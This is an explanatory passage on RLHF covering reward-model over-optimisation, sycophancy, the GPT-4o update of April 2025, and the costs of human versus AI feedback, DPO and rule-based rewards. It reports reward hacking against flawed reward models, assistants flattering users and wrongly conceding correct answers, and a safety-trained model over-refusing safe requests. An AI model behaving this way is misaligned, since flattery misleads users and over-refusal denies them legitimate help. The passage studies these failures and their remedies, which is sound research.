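A reward model will misjudge some responses however the developer handles disagreement among annotators. On a fixed set of comparisons, these errors do limited damage because the model overrates some responses and underrates others. In reinforcement learning, the errors no longer cancel out, because the policy moves towards the highest-scoring responses, and overrated responses are more common among those. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still train a bad policy if training concentrates on responses that the model greatly overrates.

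Suppose a model's responses to a prompt vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model adds a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response scores about 2.0 points above average but is only 1.6 points better than average, and the other 0.4 is error. With 1,000 responses, the top response scores 3.6 points above average and is 2.9 points better, so the error grows to 0.7.

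In this example, selecting harder always improves real quality, though by less than it raises the score. Real quality falls only if the errors are of a worse kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where the longer answer is better. The model learns that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. The three researchers, all at OpenAI, had seen models do this when a short answer would have been better.

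### Anthropic's split test

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to save copies of the policy during training, have people compare them, and check whether their preferences keep pace with the reward. Bai and colleagues devised a test that avoids collecting new human judgements for every copy, modelled on the practice of holding back data to check whether a model has merely memorised its examples.

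"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with both. The second model did not influence training, so the policy could not learn to exploit errors that only that model made. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a common set of held-out examples before comparing the scores.

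The scores from the two reward models rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave the policy a higher average score than the second, because part of the reward now came from peculiarities of the first half of the data.

The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, training each once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against the small reward models eventually did poorly when the largest one scored them. Larger reward models were also better at distinguishing strong policies from weak ones.

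The test can miss errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. Both models learned from the same group of annotators, so they probably have some errors in common. If annotators in both halves favour confident nonsense, both scores will rise as the policy produces more of it. Agreement between the scores is therefore only weak evidence that the policy is improving, though a gap between them is good evidence of a problem.

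The researchers also directly compared the reward model's predictions with human judgements for their final models. The reward model predicted much larger Elo gains during training than annotators' choices showed. Much of the difference arose because the predictions were based on single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas annotators held whole conversations with the policies they were judging.

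### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues observed that, for much of training in all their runs, reward rose nearly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence.

Their explanation starts with a small change, δπ, in the policy's probabilities. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive after any change, so it starts at a minimum, and near a minimum a smooth quantity grows with the square of the change. Nobody had trained the starting model to maximise this reward, so there is no reason to expect the reward to be at a peak, and a small change should raise or lower it in direct proportion. If the divergence grows as δπ² and the reward as δπ, the reward grows as the square root of the divergence.

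Suppose the starting model gives each of two responses half the time, and one scores a point higher than the other. Raising the higher-scoring response's probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.1 to the average reward and gives a divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 70% adds 0.2 and gives a divergence of 0.082, about four times as much.

Bai and colleagues suggested that as long as the linear relation holds, training may only make some of the model's existing behaviours more common, much as rejection sampling does. A departure from the line might then signal new skills. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward a policy can reach at a given divergence.

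Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit of this form for a simplified model of training. If the true rewards of the possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a divergence of at most K can gain no more than σ√(2K) on average. With σ at 1, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of up to 2 points, and a divergence of 8 allows up to 4. Bai and colleagues' argument strictly covers only small changes to the policy, but this proof also covers the large changes that can build up over a long training run.

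### A reward model in place of people

Researchers would need a very large number of human judgements to measure how real quality falls after its peak. Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used 90,000 of those pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

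They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, another name for rejection sampling. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises, and β sets how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain from best-of-n would peak at 1.25 points at d = 2.5 and fall to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very early in training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

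Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up under more optimisation. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and above that level more data helped. A larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

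The experiment left open how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues derived a second limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, the limit rises very slowly with M. If p is fixed and M is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm and raises the limit by about 40%. A developer with more data can therefore let the policy move further from its starting point, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, and moving further than that risks over-optimisation.

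The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but on both curves each additional comparison raises the peak score by less than the one before. The researchers used best-of-n and a calculated approximation to reinforcement learning, and did not train a policy.

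Both experiments also leave out the errors of human annotators, who can prefer a response that only looks good, because they treat the gold model as right by definition. Gao and colleagues named this omission as the main limitation of their work.

### Random mistakes and shared bias

The effect of label errors depends heavily on whether annotators make them independently. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues chose each label at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The peak score still followed the same slow curve as the amount of data grew, though the fit was slightly looser.

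Suppose 70% of annotators choose the better of two responses and the other 30% choose the worse one by mistake. A reward model trained on enough of these choices learns to score the better response log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher. Careful annotators would produce a larger gap, but the model still ranks the two responses correctly, and more labels make its estimate of the gap more precise.

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake. The reward model learns to score agreement 0.41 points higher, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. Taking a majority vote among three annotators would raise the share of labels favouring agreement from 60% to 65%.

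Anthropic's annotators were biased toward answers with dead web links, although the researchers had told them explicitly that "lying isn't helpful". The reward model receives only the text, so it can easily learn to reward links but has no direct way to learn to reward only working ones.

Bai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their reward models on pairs of responses written by people. One pair answered a question about how US presidential elections work. In the response marked as better, the assistant admitted that it did not know and suggested a web search. The other was a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward models scored the explanation much higher. The largest model was confidently wrong on three pairs, and in each it scored a polished but misleading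 answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The test may exaggerate how often this happens in practice, because researchers wrote the misleading election answer themselves and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models.

A shared bias can also come from the developer's instructions. When somebody asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Its developers suspected they had caused such hedging by telling annotators to reward humility about what the model knows. If so, the annotators were following instructions, and hiring more of them would have strengthened the habit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds another possible source: shifts in the annotators' own state.

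#### How training enlarges a bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived how reinforcement learning changes such a bias. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward/c), where c is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing earns the extra 0.41 points from the example above. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the ideal policy agrees 27% of the time when c is 1, 65% when c is 0.2, and 94% when c is 0.1. A 60–40 preference among annotators can therefore lead the model to agree almost every time. Developers have used even lower coefficients, such as InstructGPT's 0.02, but they normally stop training long before the model reaches the ideal policy.

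In general, training makes a behaviour more common when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(reward/c) among the starting model's responses. Under light training, this happens when responses with the behaviour have a higher average reward than those without it. Under heavy training, the highest scores dominate, so a few agreeable responses with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average. If the starting model almost never agrees with false claims, training has little agreement to amplify.

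### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback, and found sycophancy in all five.

The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it, and less when they claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer before the assistant replied, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even when the assistants could name the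 right one if asked.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model fitted to these features predicted annotators' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, close to the roughly 72% of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

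The effect of training was less clear. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' errors more often as reinforcement learning progressed. But when researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' errors and adopted their wrong answers less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. These results fit the view that a reward model rewards agreement as one quality among several, and that what training amplifies depends on the responses available.

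Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception. Claude 2's reward model preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was rather uneven, because the agreeable response was detailed and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, although on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeable response 45% of the time.

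Human judges also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came from convincing arguments rather than flattery.

#### A weaker preference than expected

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta questioned the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they argued that agreement counts as sycophancy only when the user's claim deserves correction. They had a language model judge how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the claim was sound. The table shows how often people preferred the more or the less agreeable response. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators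 in five countries.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of this preference is reasonable, since the difference in Anthropic's data was 14.5 points when the user's factual claim was correct. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment, but 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. How much people reward agreement with mistaken claims therefore depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to do.

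Even a small preference in a reward model may do harm, because training can greatly enlarge it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of correct claims may rightly favor responses that agree with them, but a reward model trained on it may learn to reward agreement even when a claim is false.

They found two further sources of sycophancy outside human comparisons. A small model trained with a language model as judge showed about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question, with no further training, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

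### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

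OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. In some cases the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

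OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but the new reward measured something close to user approval, so the trial was a poor way to find out whether the reward was wrong. Anthropic's split test has the same weakness when both reward models share a bias. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the results from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when other measurements look good.

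### Remedies and their limits

The standard remedy is to collect new comparisons, and Anthropic's weekly retraining was an early example. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score is β × d × log k higher than it would be with one round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

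Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining on a controlled benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. With some methods of choosing each round's starting policy, however, training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the gains shrink over successive rounds. New comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar responses, but they will repeat any shared bias if the annotators and instructions stay the same.

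The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given divergence, policies trained with it had no better gold score than policies trained without it, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. InstructGPT's poor results without a penalty are consistent with this, since an unpenalized policy can train past its peak. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also restricts what the policy can learn. The penalty limits how far a policy moves towards a bias but doesn't change the direction it moves in.

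Larger reward models did better in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments. They also cost more to run, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a developer cannot always scale them up, because each one starts from a language model that is expensive to pretrain. The paper proposes using several reward models together. If one of them overrates a response by accident, the others will probably score it lower. However, like the two halves of the split test, reward models trained on the same people's choices are likely to share those people's biases.

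Removing a shared bias requires information that the original labels do not contain. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic choices from Claude 2's reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. With this change, the reward model still did much worse than a perfect judge, which always preferred a truthful response when one was available. On the hardest misconceptions, when each judge picked the best of 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic, the original reward model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge.

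Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level while keeping the policy as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to recognise that the user is wrong, which is difficult for annotators and reward models in the hardest cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose intervening earlier, by recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the comparisons so that agreement does not earn a reward when the user needs correcting.

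## The price of human feedback and its cheaper substitutes, 2022 to 2026

Most remedies for a flawed reward model involve buying more or better human judgements. For InstructGPT, human judgement was harder to scale up than computing. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and its reinforcement learning with the pretraining term took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had spent only a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, even including experimental runs and data collection. They considered this training a better investment than a larger model for their customers' tasks.

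OpenAI kept its labelling team to about 40 contractors so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. Even with a single label for most comparisons, a team that size could judge only a limited number of outputs, so the researchers were encouraged that InstructGPT's training had carried over to code and other languages. Having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive, and a developer has to buy less feedback when the model generalises further from it.

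Comparisons also go out of date, for example when a company changes its policy on what a model should refuse. Annotators' instructions can turn out to be incomplete too. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators ranked responses to messages about self-harm and favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting such a mistake often means paying for new labels.

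### Prices and working conditions

In the 2017 Atari experiments, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, or less than a cent each. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human comparison at around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Much of the increase must come from the comparisons being harder to make. An annotator could compare two short video game clips in a few seconds, but two long answers can take minutes to read, and judging them may require knowledge of medicine or programming.

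At $1 each, the 162,000 comparisons behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant would cost $162,000, and the 1.4 million that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost $1.4 million. These are only rough estimates because they apply a 2026 price to older data.

Many developers buy comparisons from specialist data companies. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that amount would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first batches serve mainly to sort out the instructions, and the developer expects to discard more of their data than in later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

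This schedule is hard to keep because annotators judge responses from the developer's current models, so the developer needs a working training and testing system before the first delivery. Otherwise the comparisons become outdated, or the team has to keep buying judgements of models it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a finished model.

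The data companies have too few skilled annotators to meet demand. They give priority to large or famous customers, and a developer may have to book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead. According to Lambert, some companies have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. The companies' standard contracts often forbid customers from publishing the data, which may help explain why academic researchers still rely heavily on a few public datasets, such as Anthropic's from 2022.

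A comparison costs more than the annotator earns. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare full breakdown of annotation costs, although its annotators classified social media comments and did not compare responses. They earned £9 an hour, the rate that the recruitment platform Prolific recommends as good, and platform fees made up a quarter of the total bill.

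In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. This is the best-known report about annotators' pay, but the labels were for a system that detects toxic text. The report shows how badly a company's suppliers can pay for work on AI safety, but not what the people who compared InstructGPT's responses earned.

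Reading harmful text is a burden in both red-teaming and comment annotation. Anthropic's red-teaming annotators had to read the most harmful replies they could draw out of the model. Hakimi and colleagues asked people to read hostile comments about immigrants. The researchers warned the annotators beforehand, let them stop without penalty and paid them regardless of speed, but they acknowledge that long exposure to such text has documented psychological risks. They tested whether a language model could do the work partly to reduce that exposure.

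### AI feedback

AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a model and keeps the rest of the method. Constitutional AI had used it for harmlessness but did not directly compare human and AI labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They used three public collections of human choices: OpenAI's on summaries, and Anthropic's on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each collection, they trained one reward model on the human choices and another on choices made by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained one copy of a much smaller model against each reward model and had people judge the results.

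To label a pair of responses, the researchers first had PaLM 2 generate an explanation of which was better. As in Constitutional AI, they then used the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers as the label. Because the order of the responses affected the model's choice, they ran it on each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

| What people judged | AI feedback | Human feedback |
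|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

People who compared the two trained policies directly preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, neither significantly different from an even split. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model. Correcting for length reduced their win rates against that model to 59% and 61%, but they remained about equal to each other.

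AI feedback clearly outperformed human feedback only on harmlessness, where the human labels were a weak baseline because Anthropic had not defined harm for its annotators. Annotators with detailed instructions might have done as well as PaLM 2.

Reward models trained on human choices were better at predicting further human choices in all three tasks, by 5 percentage points for summaries, 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, but the policies trained against them were no better. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy does not perfectly predict how useful it is in training, and that people have to judge the finished policy.

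#### How good the judge has to be

On summaries, PaLM 2 Large made the same choice as the human annotators 78.0% of the time, and two smaller versions did so 73.8% and 62.7% of the time. The researchers compared the largest model's figure with an agreement rate of 73% to 77% between people. That comparison favors the model, because they had tested it only on examples where the annotator had been very confident, which are presumably easier.

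A weak judge was still useful. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time. In another experiment, the same small model replaced the reward model and scored each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the preference rate was 74%. Direct scoring also avoids the problem of a reward model trained on outdated responses, but the judge has to score every response the policy generates.

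The helpfulness version of this experiment used the same model as both judge and starting policy. People preferred the trained policy to that model 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by training on its own judgements, at least for a while, probably because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no benefit. A policy trained on both beat the supervised model 71% of the time, while one trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggested other combinations, such as training on AI feedback first and then on human comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

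#### The difference in price

Lee and colleagues estimated that one AI label cost $0.06 and one human label $0.67. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 price. A summary comparison took about 830 tokens of input, at 3 cents per thousand, and 61 tokens of output, at 6 cents per thousand. Each query therefore cost just under 3 cents, and each label took two queries. The human figure uses the list price of a Google labelling service, about 11 cents per 50 words, and an average reading length of 304 words. It leaves out the cost of training annotators and any extra pay for experts.

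*HRLAIF* (2024) found a much larger price gap in a Chinese-language comparison. Having three people label one pair cost ¥6.3. At that rate, labelling all 36 pairs among nine responses would cost ¥227, although the paper gives a total of about ¥150. GPT-3.5 did the same job for ¥0.32. Its labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, but a modified procedure raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and cost ¥0.35.

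By 2026, according to Lambert, an AI label from a model such as GPT-4o cost less than a cent, so the price of a human label had risen from about ten times that of an AI label to more than a hundred times. The price of human labour has changed little, while models are becoming cheaper and better at judging. The low price of AI labels also let many people who could not have afforded human comparisons experiment with RLHF.

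### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) requires less computing and engineering. In InstructGPT's third stage, OpenAI had to run four models together: the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the value function. The policy also had to keep generating new responses during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how to train a policy directly on the comparisons, using only the policy and its frozen copy.

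Their derivation starts from the same ideal policy that Shapira and colleagues later used, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(reward/β), where β is the KL coefficient, and rescales them. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π is the ideal policy, π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor for prompt x. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical. But Z(x) is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the factor cancels. The usual reward-model loss then becomes a loss for the policy:

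loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

y_w is the response the annotator preferred, and y_l is the other one. Before training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero. The predicted chance that the annotator chose y_w is therefore 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes y_w about 148 times as probable as before and y_l about 1/148 as probable. The logarithms are then about 5 and −5. Multiplied by β, they become 0.5 and −0.5, so the gap between them is 1. The predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. For a response of 100 tokens, a factor of 148 is an average change of only about 5% per token.

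Each update also gives more weight to comparisons that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

#### Tests against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the references 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

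The test on Anthropic's conversations was weaker. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get better responses from it than from a plain pretrained model, so they compared DPO with choosing the best of 128 responses, a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well or better.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* later tested the two methods more broadly and found that PPO performed slightly better, by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better comparison data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. A developer who saves money by using DPO might therefore benefit from spending it on better comparison data.

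DPO does not reduce the need for those comparisons, and its basic form trains only on a fixed set of them. Anthropic's weekly retraining had shown that it helps to compare a policy's latest responses, and a developer who wants that benefit with DPO still has to collect new comparisons. AI feedback can supply them cheaply. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, an early public dataset of AI comparisons, with starting DPO's rapid spread. Together, DPO and AI feedback let a small team train on preferences without hiring annotators or running PPO.

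### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting new safety comparisons whenever OpenAI's policy changed. They kept an ordinary reward model, trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and added a second score based on written rules. The rules consist of simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "criticises the user". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

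total = helpfulness score + w_1φ_1 + w_2φ_2 + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The written policy decides which responses should rank higher. For a request the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal comes first, a refusal that scolds the user comes second, and a harmful answer comes last. The researchers fitted the weights by minimising

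loss = max(0, 1 + total for the worse response − total for the better response)

This loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal at 0.2, a scolding refusal at 0.3 and a harmful answer at 1.5. Suppose also that the weights are +1 for refusing, −1.2 for criticising the user and −2.5 for complying, and that the grader gives every statement a probability of either 0 or 1. The totals are then 1.2, 0.1 and −1.0, which puts the responses in the right order with at least one point between each.

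Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. A language model instructed to write good and bad examples produced the responses used for fitting. The only human labels were for 518 responses, which the researchers labelled themselves to refine the grader's instructions. They chose a helpful-only model as the grader because it identified forbidden content more precisely.

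#### Results against human safety data

The researchers compared three large models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second was also trained on safety comparisons from annotators who had been doing similar work for months. The third used the rule-based reward. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | No unsafe content | No wrong refusal | Combined score (F1) |
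|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which favours models that do well on both. Rule-based rewards had the highest combined score because they caused far fewer wrong refusals. The model trained on human safety data was still the safest. The team judged only 70 requests that called for a plain refusal, but automated tests on 790 unsafe prompts from real users ranked the models in the same order for safety. By one measure, 99.8% of responses from the model trained on human safety data were safe, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 69.3% for helpfulness training alone.

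The wrong refusals may have come from imbalanced data rather than from human judgement. In the first attempt with human data, the model refused every safe request in the test, even though safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers traced this to a shortage of comparisons that ranked refusals of safe requests low, which shows how easily a set of comparisons can fail to convey the instructions it was based on. They had to repair the data, and some of the imbalance may have remained.

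The researchers could correct such problems directly with rules. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data made the resulting policy safer and reduced wrong refusals by 10%. The researchers used 518 human-labelled responses for the rules. A policy trained on only that number of human-labelled responses did slightly worse on both safety and wrong refusals than one trained with the rules.

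The method needs a strong grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next largest, which was trained with about 0.5% of the compute. The method also needs a policy that people can break down into yes-or-no statements, which is possible for the style of a refusal but much harder for the quality of a story. Mu and colleagues still relied on human comparisons to measure helpfulness.

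### Choosing which comparisons to buy

A developer can also keep human annotators and ask them fewer, more useful questions. When one response is obviously better, the developer learns little from the annotator's answer. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) measures the usefulness of a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. An even comparison scores 0.25, while one with a 95% favourite scores less than 0.05.

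Their best method works like a Swiss chess tournament. It starts with random pairs, then uses each round's results to choose the most informative pairs for the next. In a simulation with 100 items, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard method, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to recover the items' true values more accurately than the tournament method did.

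The 86% saving is unlikely to carry over fully to RLHF. The simulated annotators followed a formula, whereas real people find close pairs harder and may have no settled preference between them. The method also ranks a fixed set of items, while a reward model has to score responses it has never seen. Annotators would have to wait for each round's results, which would add to the cost if they were paid by the hour.

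Experiments with real labels have been less encouraging. Christiano and colleagues had sometimes got better results from random pairs than from pairs on which their reward models disagreed. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of selecting the most informative comments for labelling, and none was reliably better than choosing at random. They had already filtered the comments by topic, which may have left little for a selection method to improve.

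In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels all the comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labels helps identify the ones people should check. In tests on Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's summaries, this method matched the quality of full human annotation with less than half the human work. Lambert describes other recent research that also gives difficult cases to people and the rest to a model.

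### A price comparison from 2026

The clearest recent figures come from the hate-speech project by Hakimi and colleagues, who paid people $416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, after another model had selected the relevant ones for about $6. Labelling cost 8.3 cents per comment with people and about a tenth of a cent with GPT-5.2.

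The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on 1,200 comments that several people had judged. For three of the four base models, classifiers trained on about 24,800 GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels. The results were much closer with 3,800 labels from each source, so most of the advantage came from being able to afford more labels.

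These prices only partly apply to RLHF. The comments had a median length of about 14 words, and the annotators gave 8,150 judgements in 26 paid hours, or one every 11 seconds. If comparing two long responses took three minutes, a human label would cost about 80 cents at the same pay and fees, close to Lambert's figure. An AI label would also cost more because the judge would have more text to process, but it would probably remain far cheaper.

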